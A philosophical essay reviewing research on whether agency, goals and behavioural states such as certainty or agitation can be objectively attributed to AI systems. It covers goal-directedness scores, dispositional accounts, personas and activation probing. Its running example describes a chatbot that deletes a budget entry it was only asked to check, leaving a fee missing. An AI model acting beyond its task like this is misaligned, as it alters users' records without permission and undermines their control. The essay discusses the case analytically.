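The detour still strongly favours the agent description because the balloon was hard to reach by accident. Neither description predicted the random moves well, so the last result means only that the device description predicted them less badly.

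A thermostat is a borderline case of agency because the mechanical description, "if the room is colder than the dial setting, start heating", is about as simple as the goal-based one, "keep the room close to the dial setting". By contrast, "it wants to win" is a short description of the Go program AlphaGo, while a mechanical description of the network that chose its moves would consist mostly of a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

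Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective, and they call the question observer-relative because the answer depends on what the observer already knows and how efficiently they can apply each kind of description. But two people who use the same descriptions and the same starting odds will calculate the same probability, so the result is frame-relative in the same sense that velocity is.

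### Systems that would have acted differently

Past behaviour can look purposeful by accident, as when a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) therefore propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would not change if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

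In their example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse tries to go right, it gets the cheese with a probability of

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse tries to go left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.30. Suppose the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. Going left is now better, and a mouse that wants cheese will switch. It will also switch if they leave the cheese alone but change the ice so that the mouse usually slides to the side opposite the one it chose.

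Kenton and colleagues use further interventions to distinguish what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the experimenters make the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop caring about the ice, since it wanted to be on the right-hand square only because the cheese was there. Under certain assumptions, including that agents always choose the best available action, the procedure provably identifies every decision and every goal in a given set of variables.

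Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether the system includes the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, an existing thermostat would still turn it on in cold weather, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. If its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most programs trained by reinforcement learning the same way, because the training process adapts but the finished program generally doesn't.

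They also say that the results are frame-dependent, meaning that they depend on the choice of variables. If a model of the situation omits a decision but includes its effects, the procedure labels the effects as decisions. For instance, if we left out the designers who chose the thermostat's switching rule, the thermostat would appear to decide.

### Reading beliefs into a machine's states

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use an interpretation map to assign a belief to each of a machine's internal states. (A POMDP is a problem in which one has to act without seeing everything relevant about the world.) Each belief consists of probabilities for things that the machine can't observe. When an input moves the machine from one state to another, the map must assign to the new state the belief that Bayes' rule produces from the old belief and the input.

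Suppose a machine counts heads minus tails in a series of coin tosses. We could interpret it as trying to work out which side the coin favours, on the assumption that the favoured side comes up three quarters of the time. Every head then multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 3, and every tail divides them by 3. If the odds start even, a count of k stands for odds of 3ᵏ to 1. At a count of 2 they are 9 to 1, so the machine is 90 per cent sure.

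We could also assume that the favoured side comes up two thirds of the time. A count of k then stands for odds of 2ᵏ to 1, and at a count of 2 the machine is only 80 per cent sure. Both maps follow the rule, so the machine's workings don't settle how sure it is, but they do exclude many other maps. On either assumption, a count of 3 can't stand for less confidence in heads than a count of 2, because a head moves the count from 2 to 3 and must raise the confidence.

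To interpret a machine as an agent, one must also attribute a goal to it and show that its actions are optimal given that goal and the attributed beliefs. Biehl and Virgo use "agent" to mean the machine together with the interpretation.

This leaves a great deal of freedom. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) studied systems purely by their outward behaviour and proved that any system that behaves deterministically is the single best performer for some combination of goal and environment, and generally for many. They think this casts doubt on whether agents and non-agents can be told apart even in principle.

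Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, reached a related result about regulators, which are systems that keep conditions within acceptable limits. They showed that an observer can interpret any regulator as having beliefs about its environment that it updates as inputs arrive. The theorem does not guarantee that this interpretation is useful. A doorstop, for example, is a regulator with only one internal state, so its beliefs can never change. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and contrast it with that of a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue.

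### A score for the mouse

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a graded measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much better someone can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it acts at random. "Maximum entropy" means that the prediction is as random as possible given how well the system does at the goal.

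In their example, the cheese is to the left or the right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse can see the cheese and moves towards it with a probability of 0.8. Let getting the cheese be worth 1 and missing it −1. The measure then predicts that the mouse will move towards the cheese with a probability of

e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β stands for how reliably the mouse pursues the goal. At β = 0 it moves at random. The value that fits the mouse best is β = ln 2, which gives 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual moves is then

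0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random prediction gives each move a probability of one half, so it gets ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two moves.

The same behaviour gets a different score for the goal "move left". The worth of a move now has nothing to do with the cheese, so the prediction has to be a single probability ℓ of moving left, wherever the cheese is. The mouse moves left 80 per cent of the time when the cheese is on the left and 20 per cent of the time when it is on the right, which makes half the time overall. The average logarithm is therefore

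0.5 × ln ℓ + 0.5 × ln(1 − ℓ)

This is highest when ℓ is 0.5, where it equals −0.69. That is no better than the random prediction, so the score is 0.

| Behaviour | Score for "get the cheese" | Score for "move left" |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 |

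The broken thermostat is like the mouse that always moves left. Suppose people set the dial to 18 or 20 degrees equally often, and the thermostat can produce only those two temperatures. If it is stuck at 20, it gets the top score for "make it 20 degrees" and 0 for "match the dial". How goal-directed it is therefore depends on which goal we measure, but its score for each goal is definite.

The score depends not only on the goal named but also on the situations in which the system acts. If the cheese were on the left 90 per cent of the time, the same mouse with the same habits would move left 74 per cent of the time. Its score for "get the cheese" would still be 0.19, but its score for "move left" would rise from 0 to 0.12. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.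 Here it would be enough to put the cheese on the right more often and see whether the mouse followed it.

The measure also gives the mouse 0.19 for the goal "avoid the cheese", since assuming that the mouse is bad at avoiding cheese predicts its moves just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance at a goal.

### The case against objective measurement

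Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They make their case largely by changing the story of the mouse.

Rajcic and Søgaard first remove the cheese from their example. Every route is then equally good for getting cheese, so they say that wandering at random is indistinguishable from looking for it. But MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system always scores 0 for directedness towards a goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept this in a footnote and reply that 0 is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally directed towards the cheese. This is true, but equal scores of 0 don't show that any of the behaviours is directed towards the cheese at all.

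However, a score of 0 doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and evidence of whether the mouse wants cheese can only come from a grid that contains some.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They suspect that the result depends on how the problem is set up. If the goal is to end up in the black hole, both moves succeed equally well, so the measure allows only a random prediction and the score is again 0. Someone could get a different score by defining a different goal, such as entering the hole from the left, but that would answer a different question.

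Their argument about how finely to specify a goal is better. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat, and it might want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. Each description can be split further, and many of them predict the same behaviour in a small grid. The measure assigns each goal its own score, but it can't distinguish between goals that predict the same behaviour in every situation tested.

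In one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, the measure was sensitive to how finely they specified the goal, but it scored a wrong specification higher than the right one. A program had to cross a grid to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal area from length 1 to length 4, the score of the best strategy for the program's actual goal went from 37.8 to 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. When they searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The program always headed for the nearest part of the goal area, so a narrower goal predicted its moves better than the one it was actually pursuing.

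Means and ends raise a similar difficulty. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through some intermediate step, its score for that step is at least as high as its score for the outcome. If the mouse can get cheese only by reaching a certain square, the score can't show that it wants the cheese rather than the square. Kenton and colleagues' procedure can distinguish the two by breaking the connection between them. Researchers can use the same method to decide how finely to describe a goal, for example by offering the mouse a biscuit instead of cheese. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but this is common in science and doesn't make the tested distinctions subjective.

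In the last variation, two mice look for the same cheese. Each can smell it and see what the other does, and if they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on the other's. One mouse may walk away from the cheese as a bluff. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that this creates circular dependencies, which researchers can handle only with strong assumptions from game theory or with calculations that soon become too large to carry out.

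This is an obstacle to working out what both mice should do, but scoring one mouse doesn't require a solution for both. If we hold the second mouse's way of responding fixed, it becomes part of the first mouse's environment, and the first mouse has a definite score in that environment. The score may be of little use once the second mouse changes its habits. It may also be too hard to compute, and MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that large problems may be intractable for their method. But a quantity can have a value that nobody can calculate, and Rajcic and Søgaard themselves say that a failure to measure something is not evidence that it is absent.

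Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a goal-directedness score describes a relation between a system and a modelling framework. Velocity is also relative to a frame, and people measure it objectively. They also accept that such scores may be useful tools if researchers are open about their assumptions. This brings their conclusion close to the view that goal-directedness is frame-relative.

### Whether the choices are arbitrary

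The weakest step in Abel and colleagues' argument is the third premise. Calling a choice arbitrary can mean that one could have chosen otherwise, or that there is no reason to prefer one option. Their examples show that most of the choices are arbitrary in the first sense. To show that any frame for judging agency is as good as any other, they would have to show that the choices are arbitrary in the second sense.

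One of Orseau and colleagues' experiments counts against the stronger claim. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another before reaching it. When the agent descriptions allowed only one goal per run, the device description won by about a trillion to one. When they allowed the goal to change during the run, the agent description won by about 700 trillion to one. The verdict therefore depended on the choice of frame. But the frame with changing goals predicted this run far better than either alternative and made little difference to the results for the other runs, so anyone who wanted to know where the triangle would go next had a good reason to adopt it.

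Some frames also lead to mistakes. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning, in which one component (the critic) predicts rewards and another (the actor) uses those predictions to choose actions. They describe the system accurately both as two agents and, in less detail, as one, much as physicists can describe the same motion in two frames. A third description, which treats only the critic as an agent, falsely implies that the system isn't trying to influence its rewards, though it had seemed reasonable to some people. Experiments would expose the error, because both components adapt when someone changes their objectives.

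Other choices are arbitrary, but better methods can sometimes remove them. Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires researchers to label some variables as mechanisms, meaning that they control how other variables behave. MacDermott and colleagues object that nobody has defined what makes a variable a mechanism. Researchers can describe the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only when the description includes them. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure gives both descriptions the same score.

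Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible principle. If that principle works, their third premise is false in the strong sense. They could reply that preferring good predictions is also a choice, and that people want to predict different things. Someone playing against a chess computer should assume that it wants to win, but someone repairing a burnt-out chip in the same computer should think about voltages. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the best frame depends on the purpose. For a given purpose, which frame predicts better is still a matter of fact.

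Prediction can also fail to settle which description to use. The two descriptions of the thermostat are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour, so the choice between them may well be arbitrary, and it makes little difference.

Other researchers who make agency relative to such choices deny that the choices are arbitrary. Virgo and colleagues say that the observer chooses the boundary, the goal and how the system is supposed to achieve it, but that real patterns in the system's behaviour limit the possible interpretations. They also suggest ranking the choices numerically, or considering every possible boundary and goal at once so that nobody has to choose. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines agents relative to a way of observing a system and a span of time. It treats these choices as part of the description of the system, denies that they amount to "an arbitrary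 observer effect", and keeps them fixed when comparing systems.

### Whether observers converge

If frames differ in how well they predict, people with different aims might independently arrive at the same ones. That they disagree now doesn't rule this out, since people also disagreed about whether heat was a fluid or a kind of motion until physicists understood it. People may disagree about which systems are agents because the concept is still unclear, or because "agency" covers several properties that usually, but not always, occur together. A thermostat, for example, senses and corrects the temperature but doesn't plan.

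People who want to eat, sell or paint an orange all benefit from treating it as one object, partly because it holds together when somebody picks it up. The same may be true of agents. A burglar, a postman and a vet have very different interests in a guard dog, but each does better by assuming that it wants to protect the house. If observers with many different purposes find the same grouping useful, the most likely explanation is that the grouping reflects something in the world.

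Convergence is weaker evidence when the observers have learned from each other. English speakers agree about the sound of the word "dog" because they need to understand one another, and nothing about dogs makes that sound correct. People's judgements about chatbots may also agree because they have seen the same robot stories or advertisements. A better test would use observers who had different purposes and had not learned from each other. Each could choose their own variables and goals for the same chatbot and predict its behaviour in new situations. The strong version of the third premise would be hard to defend if the best predictors ended up with similar frames, but Abel and colleagues would have a much better case if equally good predictors ended up with very different ones.

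Some researchers hope to avoid frames altogether. *DiFrisco and Gawne response*, a defence of biological agency on the science writer Philip Ball's website, holds that the concept of agency is rooted in observed behaviours and their causes. It says it is at least conceivable that scientists will identify the mechanisms that make an entity capable of genuine agency. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to the intentional stance because its verdict may vary with the level of agency the observer has in mind, and prefers a theory of how agents themselves initiate action. Such a theory could allow researchers to discover some of what they must now choose. It would still have to identify what initiates the action, which for a chatbot might be the model, the model with its surrounding program, or the whole system including its training.

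Even a realist about mechanisms may need frames to describe causes. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (Evans, 2025) defends the view that causal relations depend partly on how agents divide the world into things they can use to intervene and things they can't, and on how much detail they include. A structure that is the same in every frame also constrains what they find when they intervene. A tenant who can reach only the dial will treat it as the cause of the room's warmth, while an engineer with access to the boiler will pick other variables. How they describe the dial does not affect whether turning it warms the room.

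Ines and Karl can test their frames in a similar way. The treasurer could ask the chatbot to check a new budget and report any errors, but change nothing. If Ines is right that the chatbot tends to act on its own initiative, it should sometimes delete a duplicate anyway, and Karl could no longer call that part of the job. If it only reports the duplicates, then Karl's assumption better predicts what it will do next: it does what checking a budget normally involves unless told otherwise. Ines would still be right that nobody had asked for the first deletion.

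## States that belong to a relation

The treasurer's second budget would test how the chatbot tends to act. A tendency is one kind of relational property, a property that a thing has through its relation to something else. For example, a glass is fragile because of what would happen if something struck it. Behavioural states could be relational in at least three ways.

On the dispositional account, a state is a tendency to behave in certain ways under certain conditions. The chatbot is hesitant if it would hedge, recheck its work and back down when challenged. On the response-dependent account, a text is agitated if suitable readers in suitable conditions would find it agitated. Funniness seems to work this way, and some philosophers think colour does too. On the attributive account, a system is an agent because others treat it as one, just as the treasurer is treasurer only because the committee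 treats her as one.

The response-dependent and attributive accounts both refer to people, but they differ over cases that nobody has come across. On the response-dependent account, a joke that nobody has heard can still be funny, because people would laugh if they heard it, and a chatbot's reply that nobody has read could similarly be agitated. On the attributive account, a chatbot is an agent only if someone has treated it as one, just as a person can be treasurer of a fair only if someone has treated them as treasurer.

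A text's power to strike readers as agitated is also a disposition in a broad sense, but it shows in readers' reactions rather than in the chatbot's behaviour. If people came to read exclamation marks as merely friendly, the chatbot's replies would seem calmer even though it used as many exclamation marks as before.

| Account | Ground truth | Who can be wrong | If suitable readers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
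| Dispositional | What the system would do under the stated conditions | Anyone, even everyone at once | Someone has misjudged the system, unless the tendency is only partly present |
| Response-dependent | What suitable readers would find | Any one reader, or a whole crowd of unsuitable ones | No single verdict is correct for all of them |
| Attributive | How others treat the system | Anyone who mistakes the practice, but not the whole community | The system can be an agent for one community and not for another |

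### Tendencies that are only partly present

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has long defended a dispositional account of belief. According to his blog post *How in between cases of belief differ* (2015), to believe something is to match a "dispositional stereotype" closely enough and in the right respects. The stereotype is the set of actions and reactions typical of someone with that belief. For the belief that the budget lists the hall hire twice, it might include saying so when asked, subtracting one entry from the total, and being surprised if two invoices arrived.

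In Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, the stereotype for a belief includes dispositions to have thoughts and experiences, such as a feeling of surprise. Whether a chatbot could match that part of the stereotype depends on whether it is conscious, and people can check only the other parts from outside.

Someone may match a stereotype in some respects and not in others. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the example of a person who sincerely says that all races are intellectually equal but tends to act as if their own were superior. Schwitzgebel calls this an in-between case, in which it is not quite right to say that the person has the belief or that they lack it. This differs from being half sure, because someone who was half sure would presumably sound unsure, and this person sounds certain.

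Language models offer similar cases. When the small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested stated high confidence but declined to bet on it, they matched one part of the stereotype of certainty but not another. On a dispositional account, a researcher could know everything about how such a model would behave and still be unable to answer yes or no to whether it is certain. However, the statement that the model expresses high confidence but often won't bet on it would still be true or false, regardless of what any rater thinks.

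Dispositions can also be present without showing. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, though it would survive a fall. An instruction never to hedge might hide a chatbot's hesitancy in the same way, or remove it. We can take the foam off the glass and check. A chatbot has no equivalent unpacked state, because even an empty prompt is a particular condition, so someone has to decide which conditions count as normal.

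The philosopher Curry combines dispositions with interpretation by taking the stereotype from the model an actual attributor uses to interpret people. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in a pattern that fits that model. Suppose Karl's model of a sure person allows for saying "I think" and Ines's doesn't. The chatbot's dispositions could then fit his model of certainty but not hers. Their models wouldn't change what the chatbot would do, but which of its dispositions make up certainty would depend on the person ascribing it.

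Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, contrasts Schwitzgebel's "superficial" account, which identifies a belief with a pattern in surface phenomena, with "deep" accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. Schwitzgebel admits to a nagging worry about this, because beliefs seem to cause behaviour. If being certain is just tending to answer firmly, then "it answered firmly because it was certain" explains little. It implies that the firm answer was no fluke, just as "the glass broke because it was fragile" means that an ordinary knock was enough. Explaining what produced the tendency requires a deep account.

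### What suitable readers would find

On the response-dependent account, the budget reply is agitated if suitable readers would find it agitated. We have to define suitable readers without mentioning agitation. If we define them as people who are good at detecting agitation, we learn only that a text is agitated when such people detect agitation in it. Better criteria would be fluency in the language, attention and some experience of how people write to each other.

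On this view, one reader can be wrong about a text, and so can a hundred tired readers. But if every suitable reader in good conditions would find the reply calm, it cannot be agitated. REGARD's judge models gave the reply about Zadeh twice the arousal score that people did. If people set the standard, the judge models were wrong, though three human ratings are weak evidence of what suitable readers in general would find.

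Suppose that 60 out of 100 suitable readers find the budget reply agitated and 40 don't, and that nobody changes their mind on reflection. We could say that the reply is neither agitated nor calm. We could also treat agitation as a matter of degree and give the reply 60 per cent. Ines could then no longer be right or wrong in simply calling it agitated, but she could be wrong about the percentage. Or we could divide the readers, perhaps into 60 who mostly read business letters and 40 who mostly read chat messages, and treat the tone as frame-relative.

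The choice can depend on what people want to know. A company that doesn't want to alarm its customers needs the percentage among its customers. A teacher explaining the tone of business letters needs the verdict of people who read them.

(One also has to say whether the standard is set by today's readers or by whoever happens to be reading. If exclamation marks lose their force over the next thirty years, the budget reply will either become calmer or remain agitated by the standards of 2026.)

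### One subject and fifteen observers

Personality ratings can be used to test whether an observer's judgement depends on their relationship to a system. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) had GPT-4o play 100 characters, each with a name, age, gender and a level from 1 to 6 on each of five personality traits. The prompt conveyed these levels through adjectives such as "timid" or "silent". GPT-4o also played 15 observers for each character: five friends, five relatives and five people from work. Each observer had five conversations with the character and then rated it on a 50-item questionnaire. The characters rated themselves on the same items. Finally, 16 people each read five of the dialogues and rated the character in them.

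| Trait | Assigned level and self-report | Assigned level and observers | People and self-report | People and observers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.97 | 0.55 | −0.25 | 0.48 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Extraversion | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Agreeableness | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Neuroticism | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The self-reports match the assigned levels almost perfectly, which is unsurprising because the prompt for the self-report contained the same kind of adjectives. It did not contain the conversations. One character, Ethan, was assigned the lowest level of agreeableness and rated himself 1.7 out of 5. But in a conversation with his mentor, he apologised for not being much help and agreed that checking in with the team sounded reasonable. His observers gave him an average of 3.0. Instructing a character to be disagreeable evidently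 doesn't guarantee that it will have that disposition.

The people's ratings agree better with the observers' ratings than with the self-reports on three of the five traits, and about equally with both on the other two. With only 16 raters, these figures are very uncertain. An observed correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.76.

Huang and Hadfi found that ratings of two traits depended on the observer's relationship to the character. Observers from work rated conscientiousness slightly higher than friends and relatives did, and relatives rated agreeableness higher than observers from work did. The characters may have behaved more conscientiously at work, or the observers from work may have judged the same behaviour more favourably. Huang and Hadfi mention both possibilities, but their design can't distinguish between them because each observer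 rated only its own conversations.

The two explanations belong to different accounts. If the characters behaved differently, conscientiousness is a disposition with a condition attached, such as "conscientious at work", and all the observers could be right. If the observers applied different standards, a response-dependent account has to deal with the disagreement. Researchers could test which explanation is right by swapping the transcripts. If relatives who read the workplace conversations also gave high ratings, the difference would lie in the behaviour, whereas low ratings would mean it lay in the observers' standards.

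The ratings stabilised once Huang and Hadfi averaged those of five to seven observers, which they consider a practical optimum. Even a stable average depends on who the observers are. Huang and Hadfi gave equal weight to friends, relatives and people from work, and a panel drawn mostly from work would probably have rated conscientiousness slightly higher.

### Agency as a social status

Huang and Hadfi's observers were trying to describe something about the character. On the attributive account, calling a system an agent is more like giving it a status, as people do when they appoint a treasurer. The computer scientist Jeffrey Bradshaw called these two approaches "descriptive" and "ascriptive" in 1997. Descriptive definitions list the properties that make something an agent, while on the ascriptive view, a system that one person considers an intelligent agent may not be an agent at all to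 someone else.

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, defend a version of the ascriptive view. They take from linguistic anthropology the idea that agency has two sides, flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it to achieve something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others praise or blame the behaviour, or regard it as a right or a duty. Nobody can be accountable alone, so agency arises between people, or between people and machines, rather than inside any one of them.

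Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of agents that AI researchers published in the 1990s. All six include control and the ability to design one's behaviour. Only one, by Cristiano Castelfranchi, mentions anticipation or any form of accountability. The four conditions that Abel and colleagues use don't mention accountability. Timaite and Castelle conclude that it makes no sense to say that AI models have "increasing" agency. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

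Timaite and Castelle accept that a language model's status as an agent can vary with the observer. Researchers who test models for deception, for example, often give a model a goal and then treat it as responsible for pursuing that goal. Timaite and Castelle say that language models really are agents, but only for those researchers.

They are largely concerned with blame. Suppose the two entries for the hall were both correct, one for the fair and one for the evening before it. The chatbot's deletion then leaves the fair one hire fee short. If the committee concludes that the chatbot made a mistake, it may never ask why the company let a program delete entries without permission. Timaite and Castelle argue that companies therefore have an incentive to persuade the public that their models are agents. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability because the law treats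 its product as a person. They would prefer regulators to license AI systems for particular tasks, as California has done with self-driving cars, and to decide in advance who is responsible for failures.

The concern is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that agency is only an attribution. If being an agent just meant being treated as one, a company could make its chatbot an agent by persuading everyone to treat it that way. Its advertising would then be true, and the charge of washing would be false. Criticising the company therefore requires a standard of agency that doesn't depend on the public's attitude.

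Timaite and Castelle in fact appeal to such standards. They suggest that blaming a current model is pointless because it doesn't keep learning from experience, and that its explanations of its earlier outputs may have little to do with what produced them. These are claims about the system that everyone could be mistaken about.

People who think agency is conferred could reply that only some have the authority to confer it. On this view, a licence can make a chatbot an agent but advertising can't, just as only a club's committee can appoint its treasurer. Whether a chatbot is an agent then has a definite answer in any place with a licensing law, and a person who misremembers the law is wrong. But a regulator should have reasons for granting a licence, and the obvious ones concern what the system can do.

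Timaite and Castelle's argument also covers only part of what other researchers mean by agency, which includes flexibility as well as accountability. Flexibility, unlike accountability, seems not to require other people. The ability to plan several steps ahead, or to anticipate that the treasurer will object, depends on the chatbot and may vary in degree. Someone who uses "agency" for flexibility alone can accept everything Timaite and Castelle say about blame and still measure how far ahead a model plans.

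### Attributions that nothing supports

In the film *Cast Away* (2000), a man called Chuck, stranded on an island, talks to a volleyball he names Wilson. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (Keeling and Street, 2026) uses Wilson as an example of mere anthropomorphism. Supposing that the ball has beliefs doesn't help anyone predict what it does, but attributing beliefs and desires to the character a chatbot presents makes the conversation much easier to predict.

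Treating a ball as a planner doesn't make it plan, which is a serious difficulty for the attributive account of flexibility. Paper works as money once people accept it, but if an entire island treated Wilson as an agent, the ball would still never answer.

Still, the attributive account isn't refuted just because something about chatbots explains why people treat them as agents. People accept banknotes partly because they are light, durable and hard to forge, but those features aren't what makes them money. A defender of the account can say that fluent conversation is likewise the reason people grant chatbots the status of agents, not what that status consists in. This defence works for accountability, which people can grant or withhold, but not for abilities that a system either has or lacks.

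Useful predictions don't always justify attributing a mental state either. Keeling and Street imagine Roberta playing a ruthless queen and Callum playing a rambling bard in Dungeons & Dragons. We can predict much of the game by supposing that the queen despises bards. Yet Keeling and Street deny that she has a mind, because a simpler and more robust explanation needs only the two players' minds. They argue that no such explanation is available for chatbots, and reject the suggestion that a model with a mind is playing a character without one. Critics are most likely to dispute that rejection, since the model seems to be related to its character much as Roberta is to the queen.

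### What bears the state

A disposition belongs to something, such as a model or a single conversation. Suppose that 2 per cent of all a model's replies open with "Wait", but that in conversations where one reply has already done so, 40 per cent of later replies do. Someone who asks whether "the chatbot" is excitable could get the answer no for the model and yes for one of those conversations. The answers don't conflict, because they concern different things.

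A behavioural state might belong to the model itself, with its fixed weights. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, points out that a language model does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. He finds it misleading to speak of the beliefs of something so passive, but increasingly appropriate to speak this way about the larger systems as they become more sophisticated. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, denies that people are talking to the model itself. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, one of Chalmers's reasons is that a model's behaviour varies too much between contexts to show coherent beliefs and desires. This counts against calling a model certain or agitated without qualification, but researchers can still measure how often it hedges under stated conditions.

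The hardware is a poor candidate for the conversation partner, because a machine in one city may process the treasurer's first message and a machine in another her second, while both also work on other people's conversations. The philosopher Jonathan Birch infers that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Chalmers instead identifies the partner with a thread. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes the definition of a thread as a series of stretches of processing, each of which receives the conversation so far from the one before. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world, though nobody concludes that the cart is an illusion or that its contents are a matter of opinion.

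A thread can pass from one model to another, for example when a company sends harder questions to a slower model. Beckmann and Butlin think the switch replaces the bearer. While a model writes, it stores intermediate results that later steps use. In one experiment, Claude had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and its activations represented "rabbit" before it began the second line. A different model that took over halfway through would receive the words but not the plan, so it might choose another rhyme. The new model might also be sure of something the old one doubted, even if the treasurer noticed no change in the conversation. It is therefore reasonable to treat the thread as the bearer of a continuing tone, but doubtful that it is the bearer of certainty.

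Congdon makes a similar argument by imagining two models that write a reply together, alternating tokens. Congdon hasn't tried this but expects the text to remain coherent. If it did, readers could attribute one steady mood to a reply that neither model had written alone.

The character can also change while the model stays the same. Congdon notes that a chatbot told to play a villain appears to reverse its beliefs at once. Beckmann and Butlin therefore add the persona, a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits, as a possible bearer of these states. They distinguish the persona from a role it plays. A helpful assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, whereas a model pushed further into the part does not. So when an assistant writes a panicking character's lines, the panic belongs to the role and not necessarily to the persona.

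Keeling and Street hold that the character emerges in the conversation, as the user and the model each form a picture of the other and adjust to it, rather than existing inside the model. Several models can therefore sustain one character, and the user may be partly responsible for its hesitancy. But the user's influence doesn't show that the hesitancy belongs to the user and the model jointly. A glass breaks only if something strikes it, but its fragility is still a property of the glass. To show that the hesitancy is shared, Keeling and Street need their further claim that nobody can predict the conversation efficiently without attributing to the character a mind of its own.

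Beckmann and Butlin allow that different purposes may call for different bearers. A company choosing between models needs to know how each behaves across many conversations, while the treasurer needs to know what the chatbot will do next in her own conversation. When the committee looks for someone to answer for the missing hall fee, the treasurer and the company that sold the chatbot can explain what they did. But by then the conversation may be over and the character gone, and the model will have learned nothing from the mistake.

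## Whether a model's internals supply the ground truth

The committee can't question a character that has gone, but anyone with a copy of the model could replay the conversation and record the activations. A realist who expects such records to reveal what state the chatbot was in could argue as follows:

1. A system's behaviour doesn't determine which behavioural state it is in.
2. Its activations are the same whoever looks at them.
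3. Some pattern in those activations is the state.
4. So a claim about the state is true or false whatever any observer thinks.

The first premise is the reason for looking inside the model. A chatbot that wanted a correct budget and one that wanted to look thorough could both have written the budget reply. Dispositionalists would deny that the two chatbots could behave alike in everything they would ever do, but the conclusion follows from the other two premises alone.

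The second premise is true if we set aside Searle's doubts about computation. Two laboratories that run the same model on the same tokens get the same numbers, apart from rounding. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 80 layers that each output 8,192 numbers per token, or 655,360 in all, and nobody can identify arousal just by reading them. The argument therefore depends on the third premise and on methods for finding the right pattern.

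### Probing and steering

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses sentences about countries to explain how researchers train a probe to classify a model's activations. Researchers record the activations at one layer as the model processes each sentence, then label them "true" for "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "false" for "Russia is smaller than Hungary". The probe receives only the activations and labels. If it then correctly classifies the activations for new sentences, researchers infer that the model represents truth at that layer.

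Many probes are linear, which means that they multiply each activation h by a weight w and add up the results:

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

A positive score s counts as "true" and a negative one as "false". The weights also define the direction in the space of possible activations along which the score rises fastest.

Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. A simple way to find one is to subtract averages. If two activations average (1, 2) over calm texts and (4, 2) over agitated ones, the direction v from calm to agitated is (3, 0). Researchers then give the model an unrelated task and add a multiple of v to its activations:

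h′ = h + αv

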